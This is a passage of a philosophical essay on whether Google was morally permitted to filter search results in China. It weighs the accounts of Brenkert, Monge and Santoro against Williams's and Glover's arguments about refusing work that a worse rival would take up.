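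Brenkert borrows several tests from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, one of his main sources. Kavka's 1983 essay on business ethics, *When Two 'Wrongs' Make a Right*, describes a manufacturer who pays a bribe to save a contract on which his life's work and his employees depend. Numerous foreign competitors regularly pay bribes and would gladly take the contract, and the manufacturer cannot stop them. Kavka puts "wrongs" in quotation marks because he thinks such an act may not be wrong at all. Brenkert, however, insists that anyone who passes the tests has still done wrong.

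The usefulness of guilt does not prove that anyone is guilty. Brenkert's argument about complicity shows at most that filtering is wrong when considered by itself. He relies on the idea of moral remainder to show that the wrong remains even when other considerations outweigh it. A reader who agrees with Kai Nielsen that choosing the lesser evil is simply right could accept Brenkert's criteria and mitigating steps without accepting the guilt.

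Brenkert considers whether his view would also let companies bribe Chinese officials. He answers that bribery would remain wrong and that companies would still face moral pressure to avoid it. He adds that legal and moral authorities were already fighting bribery effectively, so compromising on it is unjustified. The bribery example suggests what a change of conditions might look like. In 2006 Congressman Christopher Smith proposed a law that would have stopped American companies from hosting search engines in countries that restrict the internet. If Congress had passed and enforced it, Google would have found it much harder to argue that no authority punished the violation.

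### Whether Google's filter added anything

On the question of harm, Brenkert argues that Google's censorship is more like putting one more screen in front of a view that the government has already blocked than like dumping another truckload of toxins into a lake, which makes the lake worse.

The comparison assumes that every filter hid the same things, but Deibert cited tests by his colleague Nart Villeneuve which showed that the search engines in China removed different sites. Google at times blocked the BBC while Yahoo let it through, as Forbes (2008) reported, and Yahoo sometimes removed Voice of America while Google kept it. The companies were evidently choosing for themselves, and Deibert warned that they might block more than the government did. The claim that "the government would have hidden it anyway" therefore needs checking site by site, although these differences do not prove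 that Google blocked more than the government, since it had based its blocklist on the Firewall.

Even if Google de-listed exactly the pages that the Firewall blocked, it could add to the censorship, because de-listing also hid the pages' existence. When Human Rights Watch typed the addresses of banned sites into Baidu in August 2006, Baidu returned a link and left the blocking to the Chinese network, whereas google.cn had itself removed eight of the twenty-five sites in the test.

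Brenkert cites the same tests' finding that google.cn gave significantly better access to information overall than Baidu. This supports his claim that people in China may have been better off with google.cn than without it. But he had already argued against Google that more information in total does not make up for the loss of particular information. So he cannot use a total to settle the question of harm, at least not without looking at what was missing.

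It is also doubtful that a foreign company will stay less restrictive than its local rivals. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) compared eight search platforms in China, including Microsoft's Bing, and questioned whether non-Chinese companies resist censorship demands any better than Chinese ones.

In a note, Brenkert mentions another alleged harm, that Google's participation lent the government's censorship some legitimacy. He also mentions the opposite view, that it exposed the government's insecurity, but does not try to decide between them.

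In defining complicity, Brenkert does not excuse Google on the grounds that the censorship would have happened anyway. Yet he uses the same fact as one of his main reasons for concluding that Google's complicity was permissible. These positions are consistent, because the fact bears on how much harm Google did, whoever was to blame. But his case for permitting the complicity depends on the first premise of the "better us than them" argument almost as much as Google's own defence did. If google.cn did add to the censorship, he would have to weigh that harm against Google's other responsibilities, and he doesn't say how much each should count.

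### What a competitor's conduct can excuse

Kavka is stricter than Brenkert about when rivals' misconduct excuses one's own. He imagines two enemies trapped in a lift, each pointing a gun at the other. Each may keep his gun raised because the other does. But if the lift is full of children, Kavka finds it highly debatable whether either may do so, since the guns now endanger people who have threatened nobody.

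google.cn resembles the lift with the children in it. Baidu could hardly complain if Google matched its conduct, but Chinese users, who had broken no rule, bore the cost of the filtering. Brenkert knows this test and replies that Google does not obviously impose any further harm on them. His argument from fairness therefore needs the claim about harm as well, and gives it no independent support.

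Kavka also says that a company cannot plead self-defence if it is too large or dominant to be threatened by its rivals' rule-breaking. Brenkert rejects any requirement that the parties be equally vulnerable, because a weaker party may have to give way to a much stronger one. That is a fair point about Google and the Chinese state, but it does not show that Google's survival was at risk, and Brenkert quotes Brin as saying that it would probably be years before China brought in much profit. Google closed google.cn in 2010 and remained one of the world's largest companies. Brenkert could not have known that in 2009, but anyone who applied his criteria to Dragonfly would have, and would have found it much harder to argue that Google had to return to protect itself.

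The comparison with whistle-blowers is also loose. De George limits a person's duty to stop harm that others are doing, and it seems reasonable not to ask people to ruin themselves in a hopeless attempt. But Google was asked not to take part. People usually have a stronger duty to avoid taking part in a wrong than to prevent one, and that duty does not obviously lapse because their refusal will achieve nothing.

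If each company may filter because the others do, all of them can go on filtering indefinitely. Google pointed to Microsoft, and Microsoft could use the same argument about Google. Kavka worried about this kind of breakdown and concluded that business leaders have a special responsibility to follow the rules, because others are likely to copy them. The closest Brenkert comes to an answer is the common code of conduct, which could have bound the American companies but not Baidu.

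*Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure*, a philosophical paper on businesses that break laws because their rivals do, raises a related problem, which is that it is unclear how to weigh the unfairness a company suffers by obeying the law against the unfairness it inflicts on others by breaking it. Google avoided the worst of this problem because, on Brenkert's account, no competitor in China was refusing to censor. Google's treatment of its users needs a separate justification.

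### Commercial interests against a human right

Several of the responsibilities that Brenkert counts in Google's favor are commercial. He does not explain how duties to shareholders, or to the growth of the business, could help outweigh a human right, and Monge makes this one of her main complaints. She also points out that Google would have had no Chinese staff to protect if it had not opened an office in China.

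Commercial duties can still matter morally. In *Business Responsibility for Freedom of Expression*, a Cambridge University Press blog post about Dragonfly, Michael Santoro and Robert Shanklin argue that shareholders' property rights deserve some moral consideration even where human rights are at stake. This is a modest claim, and they still opposed Dragonfly in the form Google planned.

Brenkert's appeal to self-sacrifice has the same weakness. Morality plausibly seldom requires people to destroy themselves, but Brenkert concedes in a note that Google has no right to exist in the way that a human being might. A business that loses to a better competitor has not been wronged. Kavka similarly thinks that a company's survival matters morally only if its collapse would seriously damage the lives of its owners or employees. If Google had stayed out of China, it would have grown more slowly and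 created fewer jobs. It is hard to see how avoiding those losses could excuse helping to hide a massacre from the people of the country where it happened.

Without the commercial duties, the main consideration left in Google's favor is that google.cn could give people information they would not otherwise have found. For someone with a dangerous illness, that information might matter more than anything the filter removed. Brenkert briefly mentions providing it, among many other responsibilities, but it is the only one of them that Google owed to its Chinese users, whose right the company was helping to violate.

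## Permitted without guilt: Monge's and Santoro's accounts

Brenkert holds that Google is permitted to filter its search results but is guilty when it does. The business ethicist Rosemarie Monge rejects that combination. In a 2015 article, she argues that Google's managers had a permissible option, which might even have been running google.cn. Under Michael Santoro's fair-share theory, Google seems not to have had the relevant duty at all, which would clear it more quickly, though Santoro himself judged the company more harshly.

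### Whether Google's managers faced a dilemma

Philosophers use "dilemma" for a particular kind of hard choice, in which a person ought to do each of two things and can do either but not both, so she fails in a duty whatever she chooses. Monge reads Brenkert as placing Google's managers in this position, with a duty to develop the business, which meant entering China and filtering search results, and a duty to keep out of the censorship.

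Her main argument against dilemmas of this kind is that they lead to a contradiction. Bernard Williams and Alan Donagan had both pointed this out, though they drew different lessons from it. A dilemma consists of three statements:

1. I have a duty to do A.
2. I have a duty to do B.
3. Doing both is impossible.

Two principles that sound like common sense then create a contradiction. "Agglomeration" holds that separate duties combine into one, so statements 1 and 2 give me a single duty to do both A and B. "Ought implies can" holds that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do, so I must be able to do both, which statement 3 denies. Anyone who keeps both principles has to say that the three statements are never all true.

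Believers in dilemmas must therefore reject at least one of the two principles. Williams abandoned agglomeration, and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued against both. An everyday case gives their position some support. A man who has promised to attend two friends' weddings, which turn out to be on the same afternoon, seems to have an obligation to each friend but no third obligation to be in two places at once. Monge sides with Donagan, who thought that dropping either principle would sacrifice something basic to morality. She cites other philosophers' defences of the principles rather than giving her own, so her argument will not persuade anyone who already finds the wedding case convincing.

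The contradiction also does less damage to Brenkert's account than Monge needs. It arises only if both duties are still fully in force after everything has been weighed. Brenkert says that Google could rightly have stayed out of China, so he cannot think it was strictly bound to go in. He can also say that one duty outweighed the other, and that the outweighed duty still left Google owing something. Monge has to defeat this idea of a moral remainder.

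### What regret can show

Williams had used feelings of regret as evidence for dilemmas. One of his examples is Agamemnon, whose duty as commander of the Greek army conflicted with his duty as a father when the goddess Artemis turned against the expedition. Standard moral theories imply that only the stronger duty still binds him, so if he chose correctly, it is irrational for him to agonise over his choice. Williams thought the agony made sense, because Agamemnon could reasonably believe that he had done something he ought not to have done.

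Monge answers with an argument from the philosopher Philippa Foot, who pointed out that Williams assumes what he needs to prove. People often feel guilty when they give away the belongings of someone who has just died. The feeling seems natural, but nobody concludes that they have done wrong, so guilt alone cannot show that a wrong took place.

In Foot's example, someone breaks a promise to meet a friend in order to drive an accident victim to hospital. She thinks we regret the friend's wasted afternoon, not breaking the promise as such. If an emergency had also kept the friend from coming, he would have lost nothing, and Foot thinks there would be nothing to regret.

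The same test applies to google.cn. Suppose nobody in China had typed in a sensitive query during its four years. On Foot's view Google would have nothing to regret, while on Brenkert's it would still have joined a scheme to deny people their right to information. People did type such queries, and some of them saw pictures of tourists smiling in Tiananmen Square. Foot can call that a real loss and say that Google should try to make up for it. But on her view Google hasn't wronged the users, so they aren't entitled to demand it, just as a friend I inconvenienced for a good reason can hope I'll make it up to him but can't insist.

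Monge makes a similar point about one of Brenkert's examples of moral compromise, a mother who gives up her career for her family. She sacrifices something valuable, but she wrongs nobody, because she had no duty to pursue the career. A company that passes up a profitable market looks much the same, unless its managers had a duty to somebody to enter it.

### What managers owe their shareholders

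Second, Monge grants that dilemmas exist but denies that Google's managers were in one. A true dilemma would require their duty to the business to be as strong as their duty not to violate human rights. The economist Milton Friedman's view of management might seem to imply a duty that strong. He held that managers work for the shareholders and should do what the shareholders want, which is usually to make as much money as possible.

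In one reply, the legal scholar Lynn Stout argues that shareholders do not own the corporation. They own shares, which give them a contract with it, much as lenders and employees have. Corporate law also gives them little control over managers. Their voting rights are narrow, and under the business judgment rule, courts seldom let them sue over a decision that turned out badly.

Monge's better reply works even if shareholders do own the company. A promise gives me a strong reason to do what I promised, but it does not commit me to using any means necessary. If I promise to repay a loan by Friday and am short on Thursday, my promise does not commit me to robbing someone. A manager's duty to seek profit likewise covers only morally permissible means, so a manager who turns down a wrongful one has not failed anybody.

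This argument is more persuasive than the one about contradictions, because we can accept it without settling how "ought" works. But it weakens the case for google.cn. If the managers owed their shareholders nothing that required wrongful filtering, they could have stayed out with a clear conscience, and the commercial reasons for going in become much weaker. Monge accepts this, calling it "wrongheaded" to say that securing the company's survival could permit it to violate human rights. So to allow that google.cn was permissible, she has to show that filtering was not a violation.

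She also considers whether managers might face dilemmas because large corporations are political actors, as some business ethicists now describe them. Philosophers usually discuss dirty hands in connection with politicians. Officials have to be more impartial than private people and give more weight to consequences. That is why writers on the subject like the case of the ticking bomb, in which a politician must decide whether to torture a prisoner to save a city. If corporations are political, their managers might face similar choices.

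Monge replies that the people who call corporations political want them to do more to protect rights, not to have a reason to override rights to keep a firm in business. She adds in a note that managers lack the impartiality of public office. We expect a manager to favour the firm's own investors, staff and customers, but we would call the same behaviour favouritism in a minister. We also do not usually ask managers to calculate what would be best for the world.

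This is awkward for Google's defence, which was a calculation of that sort. When Eric Schmidt talked of an "evil scale", he was weighing the interests of a fifth of humanity as a head of government might. A search company's managers hold no public office, so it is unclear who authorised them to trade some Chinese users' access to political information for other users' convenience.

### Helping with someone else's wrong

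Monge's case for permission depends on her claim that the Chinese government violated its citizens' rights and Google contributed to the violation. She reasons that a person can violate a right only if someone holds that right against them, and Brenkert himself makes governments mainly responsible for the right to information. Contributing is still objectionable and needs a justification, but it is easier to justify than committing a human rights violation oneself.

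Brenkert can answer this, because he holds that companies violate the right when they join others in closing off every route to a page. Monge also says that Google could be guilty only if it had a duty to promote freedom of information, but Brenkert requires only that companies not block it. It is less clear than Monge suggests whether Google violated the right or merely helped to violate it.

Monge's argument is stronger when she says that some forms of complicity are worse than others, an idea she shares with the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. The United Nations adopted a version of this idea in 2011, when its Human Rights Council endorsed guiding principles for business. Under these principles, companies should treat the risk of contributing to "gross" abuses as seriously as the risk of breaking the law. Monge does not think Google's filtering contributed to a gross abuse,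 though she grants that it had bad effects on people's rights. But she gives no test for distinguishing gross abuses from lesser ones, and someone who considers concealing a massacre a gross abuse would reach a stricter conclusion from the same principles.

### The two conditions

Monge justifies complicity by looking at what the managers intend. The Chinese government wanted to restrict what its citizens could read. Google's managers, as she understands their statements, wanted to give those citizens more and better information and to help change the political environment over time. She proposes two conditions for taking part:

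- The managers must intend to minimise the company's complicity and must act on that intention. In many cases this includes working to change the conditions that make the complicity necessary.
- They must tell the people with a stake in the company that they recognise the interests being harmed and are committed to minimising their part in it. This might involve working with human rights organisations.

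Wanting profits, jobs or the firm's survival is not enough to meet Monge's conditions. She intends them to distinguish a company like the Google she describes from Microsoft or Yahoo, if those two merely wanted to protect their market position.

Monge's reasoning resembles the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas. Under that doctrine, an act with a good aim can be permissible even though it causes harm, as long as the person foresees the harm without intending it and the harm is not out of proportion to the good. Monge says that her account is stricter, since managers must positively aim to reduce their complicity. It is less strict in another respect, because double effect forbids using the harm as a means, and Google removed pages as its means of being allowed to operate. Google could say that it intended only the removal and merely foresaw that users would stay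 ignorant, but the two are hard to separate because the government demanded the removal to keep users ignorant. Monge's conditions also include no test of proportion, although she co-wrote a 2020 article on intentions and proportionality in business, according to the Mendoza College of Business publications list.

In practice, Monge's conditions call for many of the steps on Brenkert's list, but she sees a difference in purpose. Brenkert wants Google to reduce the damage, while Monge wants it to act against the cause. The notice on google.cn's results pages reduced the damage a little. To meet Monge's condition, Google would also have had to work to end the censorship, and Human Rights Watch found in 2006 that the companies were making little effort even to resist it.

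The word "minimise" raises a deeper problem, because Google could have reduced its complicity to nothing by staying out of China. Monge must therefore mean that managers should minimise their complicity once they have decided to take part. But the conditions were supposed to help decide whether they may take part at all. She describes institutions that make it difficult to avoid furthering another's wrong, which fits a firm already established in a country when its government turns repressive. It doesn't fit Google, which had its servers and staff elsewhere and chose to enter China.

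### The firm that sells torture instruments

Monge herself raises the hardest objection to her account. In her example, a government that tortures its enemies wants to buy instruments for doing so. The managers of one firm speak out against torture and express concern for the prisoners. They then design instruments that are more efficient or less painful than their competitors' and sell them to the government. The managers seem to have met both conditions, but it would be horrifying to call what they did permissible.

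The firm is making a "better us than them" argument, and in some ways it is stronger than Google's. If the firm's instruments do replace crueller ones, every prisoner gains, whereas a user who switches from Baidu to google.cn may learn nothing more about the subjects the government wants to hide.

One of Monge's three replies is that her conditions are necessary but perhaps not sufficient, so meeting them does not prove that the firm acted permissibly. This protects her account from the example, but she admits that it also means nobody can use the conditions alone to clear Google.

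Monge also suggests that some wrongs are too grave to assist. Violating freedom of expression is bad, but torture is much worse, so complicity in censorship might be permissible where complicity in torture is not. Most people would agree, but this distinction depends on the gravity of the wrong rather than on the managers' intentions. Monge leaves the fuller justification to future research. Google's critics could reasonably ask for it before accepting her conclusion, since they disagree with Google about how grave political censorship is.

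Her remaining reply is that selling torture instruments could never be a permissible business, whereas running a search engine plainly is one. But critics objected to the blocklist, not to Google's running a search engine, and a legitimate business can still provide an illegitimate service. A locksmith who opens a stranger's front door for a burglar cannot defend himself by saying that locksmithing is honest work.

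### How outsiders could check an intention

Monge imagines two companies in China that take the same steps, one to minimise its complicity and the other to avoid bad publicity. She gives two reasons to care about the difference. Her first is that the steps would probably not stay the same for long, because managers who care only about their reputation will do less. If so, outsiders can judge the steps directly and use the intention only to predict what the company will do next. Her second reason is that managers with the right intention show better moral character. That may well be true, but the people searching would get the same results from either company.

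Her evidence about Google consists mostly of what Google said. She relies on its blog posts, on news reports and on Sergey Brin's remarks about how hard he found the decision after a childhood in the Soviet Union. A company that wanted only market share would also have had good reason to publish similar posts. People within a company also want different things, and even those who state the same intention can disagree about what it requires. Monge reports that when Chinese censorship tightened, Brin pushed for Google to leave and Schmidt pushed to stay, and that Schmidt too gave long-term change as his reason.

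Better evidence comes from choices in which the company gives something up, as Google gave up business in China by keeping Gmail out of the country to protect its users. Commitments that outsiders can hold a company to are also useful. Forbes' *Why Google Should Stay Out of China* (2018) recounts that Google helped lead the Global Network Initiative, which a group of internet companies, civil society organisations, academics and investors set up in about 2008 to promote free expression and protect users' privacy. Monge's requirement of openness seems to call for this sort of cooperation, though the initiative came more than two years after google.cn opened.

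Dragonfly did badly on the same test. Google had announced google.cn, but the public learned of Dragonfly from leaked documents. Even Jack Poulson, a research scientist whose work fed into the project, had not known that it was meant for the censored Chinese market, according to the Cambridge University Press blog. A company cannot express its good intentions to the people affected while hiding the project from them and from some of its own staff.

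After the leak, Google told human rights groups that it was not close to launching a search product in China and that it took its obligations under the Global Network Initiative seriously. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google's Dragonfly* points out that it is hard to see how Dragonfly could have met those obligations. A Chinese law in force since June 2017 required companies to register users under their real names and store data inside the country. In 2006 Google had protected its users by keeping their email outside China, and the law threatened that protection.

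Poulson (2018), who resigned over the project, quotes John Hennessy, chair of Google's parent company Alphabet, in *Google needs to clarify its position on human rights*. Asked whether a censored search engine would benefit Chinese users on balance, Hennessy replied, "Anybody who does business in China compromises some of their core values." In this answer, Hennessy admits that something of value is lost, as Monge's openness condition requires, but he does not commit to losing as little as possible.

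### Santoro's fair-share theory

Santoro focuses on what a company is able to do, rather than on what it intends, as Monge does. His fair-share theory, published in a 1998 article about multinational firms in China, divides responsibility for human rights among all the parties that might bear it, including governments and companies. Brenkert identifies two of its tests as relevant to complicity. A company has a duty concerning a right only if it can substantially influence the government's policy and can bear the losses when the government retaliates.

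Brenkert considers how this would apply to Google. The company had no prospect of changing Chinese censorship policy. It could survive retaliation in the short run by leaving, but it would lose what was expected to become the world's largest internet market, and Santoro had written that most multinational firms had little capacity to withstand the Chinese government's retaliation. On this view, Google fails both tests, so it has no duty to refrain from filtering, cannot be complicit, and bears no guilt because it did nothing wrong.

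Brenkert calls this "an open door to irresponsibility", since weakness would excuse a company's part in almost any abuse. The theory could even reward a company for going into China, because its duties would become lighter as it built a larger business there and had more to lose from retaliation.

The objection is convincing against the theory as Brenkert applies it, but he may be applying it to the wrong kind of duty. If a village floods, only households that own pumps have a duty to help drain the streets, but no household may open the sluice gate. It makes sense to divide the work of helping by ability and cost, but much less sense to excuse harm on those grounds. Santoro's tests would be a reasonable guide to which companies should press Beijing to change its laws, but they are a poor guide to whether a company may compile a blocklist.

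Brenkert also considers the cost of refusing, but only later, when he asks whether Google's complicity was justified. He therefore disagrees with the fair-share theory partly about where that cost belongs in the argument. As he presents the theory, a company has no duty to begin with if the cost is high enough. In his own account the duty remains, and the cost can excuse the company only if the company also tries to put things right.

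Santoro's 2009 comments on the internet companies do not fit Brenkert's application either. He argued that search providers in China had a duty to promote their users' freedoms. In a passage Monge quotes, he also wrote that all the internet companies had, to varying degrees, "dirtied their hands by directly and actively participating in some form of censorship". Brenkert was working from Santoro's earlier publications, so Santoro may have changed his mind, but it seems more likely that he never meant the tests to excuse a company's own participation. He continued to defend the theory in *Post-Westphalia and Its Discontents* (2010), proposing it as a way to clarify what corporate complicity means.

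Monge has a different worry about theories that base companies' human rights duties on their power. If Google's power created the duty, Chinese users would have a claim against Google itself for less censored results. She also cites Patricia Werhane, another business ethicist, who argued that people alarmed by corporate influence over politics should try to reduce it. A theory under which companies are expected to change government policy seems to require that they have more influence.

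### Whether Google should have gone back

Santoro returned to the case when Dragonfly became public, in the Cambridge University Press post he wrote with Robert Shanklin, a philosopher at Santa Clara University. They ask whether Google should re-enter the Chinese search market and call doing so "probably unethical." They say no to Dragonfly, which they regard as just another censored search engine, but "quite possibly" to an imagined "Dragonfly 2.0" that would somehow comply with Chinese rules while giving people meaningfully better access to free speech. *Other Writing*, the publication list on Santoro's website, also records an article by the two of them, *Google Re-Enters China*, as in submission in 2019.

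Their reason for rejecting Dragonfly is largely practical. Google's earlier censored search engine had not worked, and free speech in China had worsened under Xi Jinping, so they expected Google to fail again. This does not settle whether they would reject a censored service that was likely to succeed. They also do not explain how a better version could satisfy the censors. A government that wants certain pages hidden will not license a search engine that finds creative ways to show them.

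They think many people in China would welcome Google back, even with censorship, as better than the Chinese alternatives. They also argue that a company's obligations can be absolute when it might instigate violence or be complicit in it, but that many other cases need finer judgment. Censorship is apparently one of those other cases, which brings their view close to Monge's answer about the torture firm.

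Santoro and Shanklin disagree with Monge about the shareholders. They write that Google "ultimately failed its duty to return value to stockholders" when it left China in 2010. Monge's argument about promises implies that Google did not fail in this duty if staying would have required wrongful means. However, she also thinks that filtering might have been permissible complicity. If it was, it was not a wrongful means, and her argument would not excuse the managers for giving up the market. She could answer that shareholders have no right to demand everything that a company is permitted to do. But if morality permitted either choice, a manager who refused to filter would need some further reason for asking the shareholders to bear the loss.

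## The case for refusing even if a worse actor takes the place

A manager could give Google's shareholders three kinds of reason to stay out of China. The argument from rights is that filtering would wrong both the people looking for the hidden pages and the people who wrote them. The argument from integrity is that a company that exists to help people find things would be working to hide them. The argument from precedent is that filtering would make it easier for other companies to censor and for other governments to demand censorship. Some of these arguments are stronger than others against the reply that a worse search engine will take Google's place.

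### The rights of the people censored

The business ethicist Richard Spinello makes the most absolute case for refusal in *Internet Companies and the Great Firewall of China*. He concludes that a socially responsible company must not help carry out an authoritarian government's censorship. He reasons from the natural-law tradition, which holds that we can work out some moral requirements by reflecting on what human beings need to live well, and that no government can cancel them. He counts free expression among the natural rights. On this view, it would be wrong for Google to censor search results even if Chinese law made that a condition of its licence.

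Spinello's argument does not depend on what Baidu does. But natural-law thinkers have traditionally allowed some kinds of help with a wrong. Catholic moralists condemn all formal cooperation, in which the helper shares the wrongdoer's aim, but allow material cooperation, in which the helper does not, if the help is remote enough and the reason for it is good enough. A postman who delivers a blackmailer's letters, for example, has usually done nothing wrong. Google could say that it never shared the government's aim, but its help was hardly remote, since its own engineers compiled the blocklist and removed the pages. Spinello's conclusion is therefore plausible on natural-law grounds, but the right to free expression alone is not enough to support it.

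In *Is Google Obligated to Stay out of China?* (2018), the philosopher Kenneth Boyd reaches a view similar to Brenkert's with less theory. Neither excuses Google on the grounds that the censorship would go on anyway or that the law required it, since Google could stay out of China.

Yahoo's record in China is a good test of how far a company can excuse its actions by pointing to others willing to take its place. Yahoo opened an office in Beijing in 1999 and stored its Chinese email data on servers inside the country. In April 2005 a court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison for "divulging state secrets abroad". Court papers released by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders showed that Yahoo had given the authorities information linking him to material on a dissident website in the United States. Human Rights Watch found that Yahoo's information had helped to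 convict three more government critics. Li Zhi was sentenced to eight years, Jiang Lijun to four and Wang Xiaoning to ten.

*How Multinational Internet Companies assist Government Censorship in China*, a chapter of Human Rights Watch's 2006 report, records Yahoo's reply that it had to obey lawful demands wherever it operated and that the police do not usually explain what a request is for. When a shareholder representing Amnesty International challenged Yahoo's executives to call publicly for the prisoners' release, they declined. Jerry Yang, a co-founder, said that "we don't have a lot of choice once we are in the country". That was a fair description of Yahoo's position by then, and it is a good reason to think hard before going in. Human Rights Watch concluded that a company with user data on Chinese servers probably cannot avoid taking part in repression, and advised companies to store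 the data elsewhere. Google had already decided to keep Gmail out of China, so it can't be accused of doing what Yahoo did.

Few people would excuse Yahoo for informing on Shi Tao on the grounds that another company would have done it, although Yahoo could have made a strong case that one would. Every Chinese email provider also answered such requests, and Jack Ma, whose company Alibaba took over Yahoo's Chinese business in 2005, said he would have done the same in Shi's case. If Shi had used a Chinese service, he might well have gone to prison anyway. He could still complain that Yahoo had informed on him, and Yahoo could not answer that complaint by pointing to others who were willing to inform.

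Some of the people with the most reason to complain about the American companies still wanted them to stay. In December 2005 Microsoft deleted the blog of Zhao Jing, who wrote as Michael Anti and had called for a boycott of a Beijing newspaper after the authorities removed its editors. Zhao said that he would rather not have been censored but that Chinese people were probably still better off with Microsoft and Google in the country. He called Yahoo's conduct unforgivable, however. Another blogger, Chiu Yung, argued that Microsoft had been right to sacrifice Zhao, because otherwise every Chinese blogger might have lost the service.

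Zhao can forgive a company for what it did to him, but he can't forgive it on behalf of others. Rights are meant to limit the kind of reasoning Chiu uses. If people have a right not to be silenced, a company may not silence one of them merely because the rest will benefit. Most of those affected didn't agree with the censorship, either. In the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' 2005 survey, only 12 percent of internet users thought controlling political content was a good idea.

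If Baidu was the worse censor, someone who switched from it to google.cn could have found more of what the government wanted to hide. It would be strange to deny her the better service out of respect for her right to information. The owner of a de-listed website has a stronger complaint, because the site lost its place in Google's results. So does a user whom Google sent from its unfiltered page to google.cn, because she lost results that she could have had before. Baidu's heavier censorship doesn't make up for either loss. The argument from rights therefore still applies when the rival is worse, but to fewer people than Spinello's general prohibition suggests.

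### Integrity and the chemist who needs a job

The best-known example of someone deciding whether to let a worse person take his place comes from Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to work to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who is likely to push it along faster. The older chemist wants George to have the job partly because of this other man's zeal.

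A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total good they produce, has to say that George should accept, because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams traces this answer to what he calls negative responsibility, the idea that I am as responsible for what I fail to prevent as for what I do myself. If only the resulting state of the world matters, it makes no difference whether I or someone else causes a bad result.

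Williams thinks this leaves out something about what it means to have convictions. George's opposition to these weapons may be part of what his life is about, rather than a taste he could weigh against his other tastes. The utilitarian asks him to set it aside because of other people's plans: the laboratory wants weapons, and the keen rival wants to make them. George's own plans would count only as one set among everyone's in working out the best available outcome. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, and concludes that the utilitarian answer is wrong in his case.

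google.cn resembles George's job in several ways. The work went against what the company said it stood for, and a less reluctant competitor was ready to do it. When Schrage warned that Chinese users would end up depending on search engines without Google's commitment to information, he was making the older chemist's argument. Williams's answer would be that Google was responsible for its own filtering in a way that it was not responsible for Baidu's. Staying out might have left Baidu with more users, but it would not have made Baidu censor them.

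Williams's argument about George is hard to apply to a company, however, because directors can change a firm's mission at a meeting without necessarily ruining anyone's life. A company's employees do have convictions of the kind Williams means. His argument fits Jack Poulson, who resigned over Dragonfly, much better than it fits Google, and it might also fit Sergey Brin. But Google could replace Poulson about as easily as the laboratory could replace George, so the argument may justify an engineer's refusal without showing that the company should refuse too.

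In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover attacked the idea more directly. He names it after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person can at least refuse to take part in a lie, so that even if it comes into the world and rules it, it does not do so through him. The principle closely fits the case of a censored search engine. Glover admires people who live by it but thinks it gives too much weight to one's own purity, since other people may suffer the consequences of a refusal. He retells a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which an angel uses an onion, the one thing a wicked old woman ever gave away, to pull her out of a lake of fire. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them off, crying that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

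Glover would say that Google's leaders should think less about how they would feel and more about someone in China who can't get a page to load. Williams expected this charge of squeamishness. He says George's discomfort expresses his belief that the work is wrong, so it isn't just an unpleasant sensation to be weighed against other people's interests. Glover accepts that such feelings can express beliefs, but thinks we should still examine them. An atheist brought up to attend church may feel guilty about lying in on Sunday, and he is right to ignore the guilt.

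Williams's second example helps show how far integrity can justify refusing. Jim, a botanist travelling in South America, comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim will shoot one, and the villagers beg him to accept. Williams supposes the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should accept. He also asks how much of an objection to killing people is an objection to their being killed.

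Google's leaders could have asked themselves a similar question. If they objected to Chinese people being unable to read about 1989, they should have gone wherever they could reduce that ignorance. If they objected to hiding the information themselves, Baidu's conduct was irrelevant. They probably objected to both, in which case it matters how much worse the rival is. If the difference is between two censored lists of search results, the case resembles George's and refusing is reasonable. If entering China would have kept dissidents out of prison, the case would have been closer to Jim's, and an appeal to the company's integrity would have sounded rather selfish, like the old woman with her onion.

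### Whether one refusal can make a difference

Glover judges acts by their consequences, yet he gives people in George's position several reasons to refuse. He first distinguishes two easily confused excuses, that my act makes only a small difference and that it makes none.

Glover argues against the first by imagining a hundred armed bandits who raid a village of a hundred people and each take one villager's lunch. A week later they have qualms, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, and nobody notices the loss of one. Every bandit believes he has harmed no one, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when many acts add up to a harm, each counts as a fraction of it, however small. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

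The same reply applies to Google's estimate that filtering would affect fewer than 2 percent of searches. Those searches would still return incomplete answers, however many others were unaffected.

The principle is less useful against the claim that a replacement would do the same harm. If another bandit is waiting to take the bean I would have taken, the villager loses it either way. People often respond by asking what would happen if everyone behaved like that. Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, finds this little help, because a proper description of the act has to include the replacement. The question about google.cn becomes "What if every company censored whenever a worse company would otherwise do it?", which raises the same problem again. Glover accepts that an act which truly makes no difference is not wrong, according to *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's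 lecture notes on his paper.

He doubts that this happens as often as people claim, because the excuse ignores side effects. A scientist who turns down weapons work might do something more useful that his replacement probably would not have done. Taking the job makes the research look more respectable to colleagues, while refusing on principle does a little to discredit it. Someone who has refused can also campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. A person who takes the job intending to do it badly has to keep up a deception, which may be hard to confine to one part of his life.

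Most of these apply to Google, some with more force. If it had refused, it could have assigned the same engineers to build tools for getting past the Firewall, and its lobbying against censorship would have been more credible. Glover concedes that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may do so little good by refusing that he should take the job. He treats a famous person's refusal differently, and gives Bertrand Russell as an example. Google was so well known in 2006 that its case was much closer to Russell's.

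A defender of engagement can also point to side effects. google.cn displayed a notice when it had removed results, and in late July 2006 Yahoo's Chinese search engine added a general notice, though Baidu still had none that August. Human Rights Watch thought Yahoo's change might have been a response to criticism, and Google's notice had at least shown that disclosure was possible. Glover's argument does not establish which side effects will be larger, and he admits that they will sometimes favour taking the job.

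### The precedent for other firms and governments

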